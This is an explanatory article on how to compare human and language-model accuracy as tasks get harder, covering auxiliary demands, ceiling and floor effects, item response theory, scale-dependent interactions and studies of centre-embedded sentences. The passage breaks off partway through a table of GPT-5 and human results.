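# Comparing People and Language Models as Tasks Get Harder

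## What it means to make a task more demanding

Researchers compare people with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving both the same questions and counting the right answers. Each count measures performance at one level of difficulty. To study the effect of difficulty, researchers use a difficulty manipulation, a controlled change that makes the task harder but keeps the same kind of question. They might nest more clauses inside a sentence, add irrelevant facts to a problem, lengthen a text or require more steps of reasoning. Then they measure how much accuracy falls for people and for models.

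Reese and Smirnova (2025), in *Human and LLM performance on linguistic test*, gave people and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, a Japanese version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each Winograd sentence has a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things, and readers need common sense to tell which. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" is the son, but if "heavy" is changed to "weak", "he" is the man. People did better than the model on the standard task, and both did worse when the task became more demanding. When Reese and Smirnova changed the content to favour the model, it did better than the people.

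Whether the model or people do better at Japanese pronouns therefore depends on the version of the test. It is hard to tell how much, because Reese and Smirnova published the work as a one-paragraph conference abstract that doesn't give accuracy rates, the number of participants or how they raised the demands. Both people and the model declined, but either could have declined much more than the other. The model's lead at the end is also hard to interpret, because it came with a change of content and the abstract doesn't say whether the model improved on the new content or people got worse.

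### The parts of a study

An earlier Winograd study, in English, has much of the detail that the Japanese abstract lacks. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) rewrote 285 test sentences in up to seven ways. They changed the tense, turned singulars into plurals, swapped the gender of the names, put active sentences into the passive, inserted a relative clause, added an adverb, or substituted new names and synonyms. None of these rewrites changed the right answer, so each original sentence is a matched baseline item, an easier version that differs only in the feature the researchers manipulate. A person or model that fails on a sentence with an added clause might have failed without it too, so the effect of the clause is the difference between the scores with and without it.

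Other studies use several versions of a task, ordered by difficulty. Each version is a level, meaning one setting of a difficulty manipulation, such as three nested clauses or 32,000 words of text. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, has an easy, a medium and a hard level for every task. The objective stays the same across levels, but the robot has to remember more, move more precisely or complete a longer chain of operations. The levels are ordered within each task but have no common numerical scale, so it is not necessarily odd for a robot to succeed at "hard" on one task and fail at "medium" on another.

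A human baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Abdou and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 12 cents an answer. Three workers judged each sentence and the majority decided. A majority vote overstates how well individuals do. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested how well readers understood sentences while they carried out a second task. It included only people with a bachelor's degree because the double task is hard to follow, and its human sample was too small for statistical tests. Some comparisons use published human scores instead of recruiting new participants. *CogBattery* (2026),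 which covers 13 kinds of psychological task, takes its human scores from separate experiments because no single group of people has done all 13.

Researchers testing models face choices with no exact human counterpart. One is how to word the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model. Human exams seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, but models can change their answer after a minor rewording, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Another is how to handle sampling. Models usually draw each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Researchers can ask many times and average the results, or switch the randomness off. For most of their models, Abdou and colleagues instead checked which of the two candidates for the pronoun had the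 higher probability, without asking a question.

The choice with the largest effect may be whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave school maths problems to open models of modest size, asking once for a direct answer and once for written steps. Across four of the models, writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points. Many models now have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. A decline in accuracy measured with this mode off is poor evidence about how the same model performs with it on.

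### Harder sums and harder wrapping

A task can become harder in two quite different ways. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the difference with a test of arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. A story or a set of pictures around the same numbers leaves the arithmetic as it was and changes what else the test-taker has to do. Hu and Frank borrow the idea from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question was confusing, or because it required the child to hold several facts in mind, while the ability under study was there all along. An auxiliary demand, in this sense, is a challenge in a test that is not part of the ability the designers want to measure. (Their experiments, on openly available models, found that such demands usually cost the smaller ones most.)

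If accuracy on an arithmetic task falls as the numbers grow, that is evidence about arithmetic, whereas a drop caused by stranger instructions is evidence about following strange instructions. Reporting the second as a limit on arithmetic is a mistake, and an easy one to make. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They recommend testing such side skills separately, so that formatting failures are not confused with reasoning failures.

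Cheng and colleagues similarly separated setting up a word problem from calculating its answer. In one problem, a worker earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The models had to give the final amount, do the arithmetic without the story, or write the correct expression without calculating it. In a further version, letters replaced the numbers. When the models had to answer directly, they made fewer mistakes in setting up the expression than in calculating it. Written reasoning improved their arithmetic without the story by 59 points on average, but their expressions in letters by only 7. Most of these models' failures came from the calculation rather than the story.

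For small children, a story problem can instead be harder than the bare arithmetic. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, cite an experiment in which first graders had to work out how many fewer marbles John has than Mary, when Mary has six and John has two. Only 27% got it right, though all of the children could do 6 − 2. The story version was harder for 14 of 18 types of problem and easier for none. Here the story format looks like a clear case of an auxiliary demand, and a subtraction test that used it would badly underestimate how well the children can subtract.

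Koedinger and Nathan's own results make the case less clear. Beginning algebra students solved simple story problems more often than the equivalent equations, although most of the 67 high school teachers in an earlier survey had predicted the opposite. The notation explains the difference. *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations* (Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan, 2008) describes a problem about a waiter who works six hours, earns $66 in tips and takes home $81.90. Students given the equation x × 6 + 66 = 81.90 often added 6 and 66, but students given the story never added the hours to the tips.

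Solving an equation requires reading its notation, so even the bare version of a problem can impose auxiliary demands. Whether reading the notation counts as one depends on the purpose of the test, not just on the item. It is part of the subject in an algebra exam, but an obstacle in a test of whether students can reason about quantities. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a task demand is informal. Psychologists can describe the demands on children in terms of memory, attention and the ability to hold back a response, but it is much less clear what the corresponding strains would be in a language model.

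Researchers also cannot assume that a change that makes a task harder for people makes it harder for models. Behavioural economists who want participants to exert real effort often ask them to add numbers or count the zeros in a large grid, and have traditionally regarded addition as the more demanding task. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks of this kind and reports that they did well at addition but struggled to count zeros. Levels ranked by human intuition may not be in order of difficulty for a model, so researchers need to check them against scores from both people and models.

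### Reading accuracy across levels

Suppose people and a model answer four-option questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. The scores below are invented.

| Nested clauses | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | +1 |
| 2 | 90% | 97% | +7 |
| 3 | 80% | 87% | +7 |
| 4 | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| 5 | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| 6 | 27% | 26% | −1 |

Plotting each column of percentages against the level gives an accuracy curve. The gap is model accuracy minus human accuracy at one level, so it is positive when the model leads. The chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 25% here. With one clause, people and the model are both at the ceiling, meaning their scores are so close to perfect that a real difference could not show. With six clauses, both are at the floor, barely above chance, and their similar scores are just as uninformative.

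Between two clauses and three, the decline is parallel: people and the model each lose ten points, so the gap stays the same. The gap narrows at four clauses, and by five there is a crossover, meaning that the lead has changed hands between levels. A researcher who tested only three clauses would report that the model is better, one who tested only five would report that people are, and both would be right. The widening of the gap between one clause and two is more suspect, because the model may have had a clear lead all along that the easiest sentences were too easy to reveal.

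Chance levels differ from test to test, and a low human score does not always mean that a task is difficult. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer a sample of 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social life. On one benchmark, people scored 68% where chance was 33%. On another, about whether a remark is supportive, they scored 45% where chance was 50%. People can presumably recognise support, but many disagreed with the official answers. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" had the label "unsupportive", while participants on average rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100. Across all nine benchmarks, participants agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time, so a model that scored 90% would match the key better than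 people do but would not obviously be better than them at anything else.

Real curves show the same patterns as the invented table, sometimes within one study. In the English Winograd experiment, the rewrites lowered people's scores by an average of 3.8 points and those of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, by 5.2 points, so the human lead widened. A version of RoBERTa with extra training on about 40,000 similar sentences lost 1.1 points, so the human lead over that version narrowed.

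Abdou and colleagues noticed that even the comparison between people and the ordinary RoBERTa can be read in two ways. People's accuracy fell from 97.9% on the original sentences to an average of 94.4% on the rewritten ones, while RoBERTa's fell from 69.8% to 64.3%. People's errors more than doubled and RoBERTa's rose by less than a fifth, so by that measure people were affected more. But each sentence had two options, so RoBERTa started only 20 points above chance and lost more than a quarter of that margin, compared with about 7% for people. Which drop is larger therefore depends on the scale, and on log odds (the logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one) it is the human one. Abdou and colleagues put more weight on the share of sentences on which the answer stayed the same after the rewrite, which was 94% for people and 79% for RoBERTa.

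People and models can also make different mistakes even when their performance declines in similar ways as a task gets harder. *CogBattery* stresses that a model may show the same effect of a condition as people do without making the same errors.

Crossovers also occur when only people are tested. Koedinger and colleagues gave college students simple and complex algebra problems, each written as a story or as an equation. Students did better with stories on the simple problems, where the unknown appears once, and better with equations on the complex ones, where it appears twice. A typical complex problem asks for the original price of jeans that cost $38.24 after a 15% discount. The original price appears twice because the discount is a percentage of it and is also subtracted from it. When the unknown appears once, students can start from the final number and undo each step without algebra.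 That method doesn't work when the unknown appears twice, so the equation notation that made the simple problems harder makes the complex ones easier.

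## Why one difficulty level cannot settle who is better

In the invented scores for nested clauses, whether people or the model came out ahead depended on the difficulty level. But even when the same side leads at every level, the size of its lead in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, a statistical theory that test designers use to build and score exams, explains why.

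### The logistic curve

Item response theory relates the probability of a right answer to the ability of the test-taker and the features of the question. Its standard formula is the logistic curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and d is the question's difficulty on the same scale. Only the difference between them matters, so a strong test-taker on a hard question can be as likely to answer correctly as a weak one on an easy question. The slope a sets how fast accuracy changes with that difference. The chance level c is a proportion, such as 0.25 with four options. When ability equals difficulty, accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect, which is 50% if c is zero and 62.5% with four options.

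Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, writes b for difficulty and multiplies a by 1.7, which only changes the units of the slope. Harris also describes two simpler versions. One drops c, which suits questions where test-takers supply an answer instead of picking one. The other, the Rasch model, drops c and gives every question the same slope.

Unlike height, ability cannot be measured directly, so the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* uses an arbitrary scale with zero in the middle. In practice, most values lie between −3 and +3. Because the scale is arbitrary, an ability of 4 is not twice an ability of 2.

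Test designers usually plot accuracy on a single question against ability, which gives a rising curve. An accuracy curve for people or for a model instead holds ability, θ, fixed and plots accuracy against difficulty, so the formula gives a falling S-shape. The curve is nearly flat at very easy levels, steepest where difficulty is close to ability, and flat again where accuracy is near chance.

If c is zero, the log odds of a right answer are a(θ − d), so they fall by the same amount, a, each time difficulty rises by one unit.

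### A constant lead

Suppose a is 1, c is 0, a person's ability is 3, and a model's ability is 4.5. The formula gives these scores at three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty d | Person | Model | Gap in points | Model's lead in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.9% | +3.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 81.8% | +31.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 18.2% | +13.5 | 1.5 |

The model's advantage is the same at every difficulty level, with odds of a right answer about 4.5 times the person's. But as tasks get harder, the gap in points grows almost ninefold and then shrinks by more than half. It is largest, at about 36 points, at a difficulty of 3.75, midway between the two abilities. A researcher who tested only the easiest level could fairly report that the two were nearly equal, while one who tested only the middle level could report that the model was far ahead.

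At the easiest level, the person is only 4.7 points short of a perfect score, so the model cannot lead by more than that, however much better it is. At the hardest level, scores near the floor limit the gap in a similar way. Ceilings and floors also make a difference harder to detect statistically. With 100 questions at each level, the usual significance test would detect the model's lead about a third of the time at difficulty 0 and almost always at difficulty 3. A result of "no significant difference" on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that two test-takers are equally good. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn against using tests at chance or at ceiling to support a claim of no difference.

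A memory experiment, *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, shows how this happens with real data. Participants studied material two, four or six times and were tested after 30 seconds, a day or a week. After a week, 9 of the 20 people who had studied it twice scored zero. The researchers acknowledged that this floor might have concealed faster forgetting among those who had studied least, because a person who scores zero cannot show any further loss.

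Tests that are too easy can distort a comparison just as much. In the N-back task, people watch a sequence of items and decide whether each one matches the item N places earlier. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* reports N-back results from 50 patients with schizophrenia and 67 people without it. Most versions were too easy for the people without schizophrenia. In a simulation, tests made up mainly of one-back and two-back versions reduced the measured difference between the groups by up to half.

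Converting scores to log odds does not help when a score is at the ceiling. A perfect score has infinite log odds, and Harris notes that a standard program for fitting these curves cannot estimate the ability of anyone who gets everything right or everything wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would score 100 out of 100 more than a third of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 99.99% would nearly always do so. The log odds of those accuracies are 4.6 and 9.2, a larger difference than the one between the person and the model in the table.

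### A lead that changes hands

In the second example, each step in difficulty costs the model twice as much as it costs people. Let the log odds be 3 − d for people and 5 − 2d for the model. (The gaps below come from unrounded scores.)

| Difficulty d | People | Model | Gap in points | Model's lead in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 99.3% | +4.1 | +2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 95.3% | +7.2 | +1 |
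| 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 26.9% | −23.1 | −1 |

On the logistic curves, people have a slope of 1 and an ability of 3, and the model has a slope of 2 and an ability of 2.5. Here the slope belongs to the test-taker, whereas in ordinary item response theory it belongs to the question and is the same for everyone who answers it. Curves with different slopes always cross somewhere, because their log odds are straight lines of different steepness.

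The same thing happens with pairs of questions. A set of course notes, *Interpreting Item Characteristic Curves*, plots one question with a slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of −0.5 beside another with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0. A test-taker with an ability of −1 would get the first right 40% of the time and the second 12% of the time. A test-taker with an ability of 2 would get them right 88% and 98% of the time. Which question is easier therefore depends on the test-taker's ability.

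Between difficulties 0 and 1 in the table, the model's lead grows from 4.1 to 7.2 percentage points but halves in log odds. In this case, the change in log odds better predicts the results at higher difficulties.

The invented scores for nested clauses in the previous section have a similar ambiguity. From two clauses to three, people and the model each lost ten percentage points, so the model's lead stayed the same in points but fell from about 1.3 to 0.5 in log odds. Ten more mistakes per hundred answers is a much larger proportional increase for the model, which had been making three, than for people, who had been making ten.

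Averaging over levels does not settle who is better either. Over difficulties 1 and 3 in the second table, people average 69.0% and the model 61.1%, an apparent lead of about 8 points for people, but the two averages are exactly equal in log odds. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that in any experiment with two factors at two settings each, the smallest of the three effects is uninterpretable. Here the effects are the overall difference between people and the model, the overall effect of difficulty, and the change in the gap with difficulty. The overall difference is the smallest, so these data support the crossover but not a ranking by average.

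### What survives a change of scale

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when the gap between people and a model depends on the difficulty level. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit of measurement. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver starts at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes from 60 km/h, so two equal increases in speed save different amounts of time.

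*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) made the point for psychology with an imaginary memory experiment. People in one condition remember more than people in another after both 5 and 20 seconds, and they also lose less in between. The smaller loss does not establish that forgetting is slower in the first condition, because the experiment measures only the probability of a right answer, while the researcher cares about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two, all of which fit the data. Forgetting is slower in the first condition on two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions on another, and faster in the first on the last.

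The crossover is the exception because it survives any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher, however much the change stretches or squeezes the distances between them. In the second table, the model scores higher than people at difficulty 1 and lower at difficulty 3, and both facts remain true after any such change of scale. The same is true when a change to the task makes it harder for people and easier for a model, even if one side leads throughout. Loftus found that researchers who know only that the scale preserves order cannot safely interpret anything weaker than a crossover, and that knowing the curve is S-shaped does not help unless they know its exact form.

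This limit is severe with only two test-takers. If a model leads people at every level and both decline at every step, some order-preserving scale makes the lead constant, no matter how many levels the researcher adds. With three test-takers, an interaction can be real even without a crossover. In the following version of an example from Loftus, the unnamed conditions are two models and a group of people.

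| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| People | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The test-takers rank in the same order at every difficulty level, but no order-preserving scale can make the gaps between them the same at every level. Suppose one did. Model A scores higher on medium questions than Model B does on easy ones (70% against 65%), so the gap between Model A and Model B must be larger than the gap between easy and medium questions. Model B scores higher on hard questions than people do on medium ones (45% against 35%), so the gap between Model B and people must be larger than the gap between medium and hard questions. Adding these together, the gap between Model A and people must be larger than the gap between easy and hard questions, so Model A should score higher on hard questions than people do on easy ones. It actually scores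 lower (50% against 55%).

If people and a model score the same at one difficulty level and differently at the next, an order-preserving change of scale cannot remove the interaction, because equal scores stay equal. But a study can only estimate whether two scores are equal, and scores at a ceiling or floor can look equal even when the abilities differ. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call these interactions "borderline nonremovable."

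They also found that psychologists rarely make these distinctions. They classed only four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as safe from any change of scale. In a separate questionnaire, they showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, invented data with an interaction that a change of scale could remove. Only four identified the problem. Studies comparing people and models have the same weakness, and they often use right-or-wrong answers or scores with a fixed top and bottom. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions in such data can appear or disappear with the choice of scale.

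### The differential deficit problem

Psychologists who study mental illness faced a version of this problem decades before anyone compared people with language models. Patients with schizophrenia tend to do worse than other people on almost every kind of task. Researchers therefore looked for differential deficits, meaning especially poor performance on particular tasks, hoping to find what specifically had gone wrong. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall being puzzled by the field's many contradictory findings and starting to suspect that some, including their own, reflected only the patients' generally poorer performance.

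Their 1973 explanation was that some tests separate strong and weak test-takers better than others do. A weaker group falls furthest behind on those tests, which often have questions of medium difficulty, so a general weakness looks like a weakness in the particular skill those tests measure.

Under a logistic curve, the same gap in ability can produce different gaps in scores. For example, a stronger group might have an ability of 1 and a weaker group an ability of 0, on two tests that both have a difficulty of 0.5 and no guessing. If the reasoning test has a slope of 2, the groups score 73% and 27%. If the memory test has a slope of 0.5, they score 56% and 44%. The weaker group is one unit behind in ability on both tests, but it trails by 46 percentage points in reasoning and 12 in memory. A researcher might well mistake this difference for a reasoning impairment.

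The constant lead in the first table can mislead in the same way. If the questions at difficulty 0 were plain sentences and those at difficulty 3 had nested clauses, people would trail the model by 4 points on the plain sentences and 32 on the nested ones. Because the underlying lead is constant, this would not show that people have a particular weakness with nesting. Where people are ahead, the same mistake produces claims that a model has a particular weakness. A matched baseline item does not prevent this. In *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, Baron and Treiman (1980) warn that when researchers give two groups an experimental task and a control task, as is common, the group difference may be bigger on the experimental task only because that task separates people better.

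In the abstract of their 1973 paper, Chapman and Chapman estimate that such artifacts cloud most of the several dozen studies of differential deficits that appeared each year. They advised matching the two tasks before comparing the groups, so that both have the same reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of measurement error) and the same spread of difficulty, judged by healthy people's scores.

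A study of difficulty cannot follow this advice directly, because it has to make one version harder than the other. It could instead compare two ways of making the task harder. Suppose people's scores fall to 75% with either three nested clauses or five distracting sentences, and the two tests are equally reliable. If a model then scores 72% with the clauses and 45% with the distractors, distractors are probably a particular problem for the model.

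Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe matching the groups. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, researchers would first find how much study time each person needs to recall half a list after an hour, and only then vary the delay. The equivalent for language models might be to choose a model that scores the same as people on the baseline items, well below the ceiling, and see whether their scores diverge as the task gets harder.

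Matching has its own problems. True score variance is the part of the spread in scores that is not measurement error. In simulations in *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well tests separated people, although it is a natural way to judge this. DeFreitas (2015), in a doctoral thesis on the Chapmans' argument, notes that many researchers cite the argument but that the precise nature of the phenomenon remains in question.

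A test can also be precise for one group and imprecise for another. In *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017) studied a task in which people watch a series of letters and give a special response to X only when it follows A. Healthy young adults often score close to the ceiling. Cooper and colleagues correlated scores on this task with scores on a memory test, both for 89 patients with schizophrenia and for 117 people without it. All twelve correlations were higher among the patients. The two abilities may be more closely linked in schizophrenia, or the letters task may have been too easy to rank the healthy group. By the same logic, a benchmark on which five models all score above 97% may be almost useless for ranking those models, though it could still rank people well.

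### What a test of the interaction can show

Researchers usually use a statistical test of the group-by-level interaction to check whether a change in the gap is more than random noise. The result depends on the scale the test uses. An analysis of percentages tests whether the gap in points is constant, while logistic regression, which works in log odds, tests whether the gap in log odds is constant. With enough questions, the scores in the first table would produce a large interaction in the analysis of percentages and none in the logistic regression, and both results would be correct.

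Log odds are not automatically the right choice. They make the lead constant in that table because the logistic curve generated the scores and nobody could guess. If the questions had four options, the gap in ability would be the same, but the gap in ordinary log odds would fall from 1.49 at difficulty 0 to 0.46 at difficulty 6. The model's lead would then appear to shrink in a logistic regression, unless the researcher first allowed for guessing. Wagenmakers and colleagues stress that a constant lead in log odds does not make the pattern on another plausible scale less valuable. They suggest trying several scales and trusting a result more if it appears on all of them.

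Percentage points are still the right unit for some purposes. A company that wants to know how many forms a model or a clerk would misread should count the errors on forms like its own, and it would be useful to know if the gap in errors is wider on the messier forms. But a wider gap does not show that messy forms hurt the clerk's underlying ability more than the model's.

Even a clear crossover leaves its cause uncertain. The argument that it survives a change of scale assumes that one scale relates ability to accuracy for both groups. That assumption fails if, for example, longer questions make a model give its answer in the wrong format more often. The model's accuracy would then fall faster than people's because of this auxiliary demand, and the crossover would be real but have little to do with the ability being tested. Sampling error can also create or hide a crossover when the scores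 are close, as Loftus notes.

The logistic curve also assumes that a single ability underlies all the answers, and Harris says that realistic tests seldom, if ever, meet this assumption. It is probably an even worse fit when some of the test-takers are people and others are language models, because the two may not agree on which questions are hard. (Researchers have begun to build difficulty scales specifically for AI systems.)

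### Beyond the levels tested

Suppose a researcher had tested only difficulties 0 and 1 in the second table and wanted to predict difficulty 3. The model lost 4.1 points between those levels and people lost 7.2. If both kept falling at those rates, the model would lead by about 13 points at difficulty 3, but it trails by 23. Extrapolating linearly in log odds gives exactly the right answer, but only because the example was built so that log odds change linearly with difficulty.

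With real data, the forecast would also depend heavily on a few answers. A score of 99.3% means two mistakes in 300 questions. If the model had made four, its log odds at difficulty 0 would be 4.3 instead of 5, and the predicted crossover would move from a difficulty of 2 to about 4.3. Scores near 100% are a poor basis for estimating how steeply a curve falls, and researchers often have the most data on easy levels.

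More questions would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not show that the curve keeps its shape. Harris points out that two curves can be close over the range of interest and diverge in the tails. Fits can also be off inside the range. In Harris's demonstration with 3,000 simulated test-takers, the fitted curve for one question predicted that over 60% of those at a certain ability would get it right, but about 45% did. Accuracy may also follow a different kind of curve, for instance when errors compound over several steps. Some limits are abrupt. A model that reads 100,000 words well can take in nothing beyond the maximum length its developers have set, and people who can follow a hard sentence with effort may give up on a harder one. Predicting accuracy on eight nested clauses from results on one to four assumes that the curve continues as before, which those results cannot test.

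## Deeper nesting in sentences and in beliefs

A writer can make a sentence deeper one clause at a time without using harder words, so nested clauses give researchers a difficulty manipulation with clear levels. Psycholinguists have studied people's trouble with them since the 1960s. In centre-embedding, a clause sits in the middle of another clause and separates its subject from its verb. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, number the levels by how many clauses come between the first noun and its verb:

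- Level 1: The cat that the dog chased ran.
- Level 2: The cat that the dog that the girl owned chased ran.
- Level 3: The cat that the dog that the girl that the teacher praised owned chased ran.

The level 3 sentence combines four simple statements: the teacher praised the girl, the girl owned the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat ran. But readers see all four nouns before any verb, and the verbs then come in reverse order, with the first verb belonging to the last noun. Readers have to remember each noun until they reach its verb, and each level adds another noun.

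Length alone doesn't make a sentence hard to understand. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) contrasts "The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched visited called the dancer" with "The reporter watched the doctor who visited the actor who called the dancer". Both use the same words to describe the same events, but the second is easy because readers can finish processing each event before the next begins. They could continue through many more such clauses. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* makes the same distinction: the number of elements limits how well people can process a nested structure as they go, but not how well they can process a chain that just continues.

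Nesting also slows reading, though not quite as memory theories predict. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) had 475 English speakers read sentences one word at a time at their own pace. On average they spent 490 milliseconds on the main verb in sentences like "The violinist leaves the stage" and 583 in sentences like "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage". With a second clause inside the first, as in "The violinist that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed leaves", the average fell to 553.

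Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may find the structure easier the second time they meet it within a sentence, but they leave the question open. Some readers may instead have lost track and pressed on. Because of a programming error, the dataset has only each participant's overall comprehension score, so nobody can check whether people understood the sentences they read quickly. To compare understanding, researchers need questions with right answers. (They also ask people and models whether such sentences are grammatical, but the meaning of those judgements is disputed.)

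### Six levels of centre-embedding

Madhusudan and colleagues built CenterBench, a test with 360 centre-embedded sentences, 60 at each of six levels of nesting. Half the sentences at each level are plausible, and the other half are implausible because the researchers swapped verbs between the characters, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Someone who used only grammar to work out who did what should do equally well on both halves. There are six questions about every noun, 9,720 in all. Easy questions ask what a character did or who did something to it, medium ones ask for a count of the characters or a single link between two of them, and hard ones ask about chains of events.

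The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now more than a year old. Without thinking mode, their accuracy fell from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 the models did better on plausible sentences, and by level 6 the average difference was more than nine percentage points. The models probably relied more on what usually happens as the grammar became harder to follow. But when the question was about the consequence of a character's involvement, they did worse on plausible sentences (14.8%) than on implausible ones (20.4%).

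The models got only about 80% at level 1, which is odd because one nested clause isn't difficult. On plausible level 1 sentences, Claude scored 99.2% on easy questions, 95.7% on medium ones and 44.5% on hard ones, so nearly all of its errors came from the hard questions. One of these, about the sentence "The dog that the mailman startled barked", asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the right answer is "none". A reader could understand the sentence and still not guess that answer. The strange wording is an auxiliary demand that lowers accuracy at every level. The effect of nesting is clearer on the easy questions, where Claude's accuracy fell between levels 1 and 6 from 99.2% to 80.9% for plausible sentences and from 95.4% to 43.0% for implausible ones.

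With thinking mode on, Claude's accuracy on implausible level 6 sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9% for easy questions and from below 20% to about 60% for hard ones. Thinking sometimes lowered accuracy, as on medium questions about implausible level 1 sentences, where Claude fell from 95.0% to 82.5%. Madhusudan and colleagues found written reasoning in which a model counted the characters correctly and then changed its answer.

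The human baseline comes from a pilot with 24 volunteers. The researchers picked one plausible and one implausible sentence at each of levels 1 to 4. Each volunteer answered six questions about a single sentence, with three volunteers per sentence. The table compares their scores on plausible sentences with Claude's average over easy, medium and hard questions.

| Level | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude with thinking |
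|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 67% | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% | 86% |
| 4 | 72% | 58% | 86% |

On these figures, Claude without thinking trails people at level 1, leads at levels 2 and 3, and trails again at level 4. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies as sentences get harder. But each human score comes from only 18 answers, so the rise from 39% to 72% is the difference between 7 and 13 right answers. A score of 72% from 18 answers has a standard error (its typical variation between samples) of √(0.72 × 0.28/18), or about 11 percentage points. An exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

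Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 18 answers as independent when they come from three people reading one sentence. If each person had got every answer right or every answer wrong, depending on whether they understood the sentence, the standard error would be more than 25 points. The volunteers also differed from level to level, and the one sentence chosen for level 4, or the character the questions were about, may have been easy by chance. So the rise at level 4 may well be noise, and so may the finding that plausibility helped people at levels 2 and 4 but hurt them at level 3. There are no human scores at levels 5 and 6, where the models did worst.

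### Seven structures with matched baselines

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, collected far more human data on a wider range of sentences. They tested people and 31 models on seven structures that psycholinguists know to be difficult, and wrote a matched baseline item for each sentence. Each of the 5,380 human answers came from a person who saw only one test sentence and one question. Each human score on the difficult sentences is based on 240 to 450 answers, so its standard error is about two or three points.

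Four of the structures are garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they then have to undo. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first think the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. The other three are double centre-embedding (level 2 in CenterBench), sentences with several negations, and sentences with two similar nouns that are easy to confuse. The researchers compared GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off.

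| Difficult sentence | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, low effort, baseline items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3% | 32% | 87% | 27% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5% | 45% | 81% | 80% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7% | 45% | 92% | 53% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7% | 65% | 94% | 98% |
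| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0% | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

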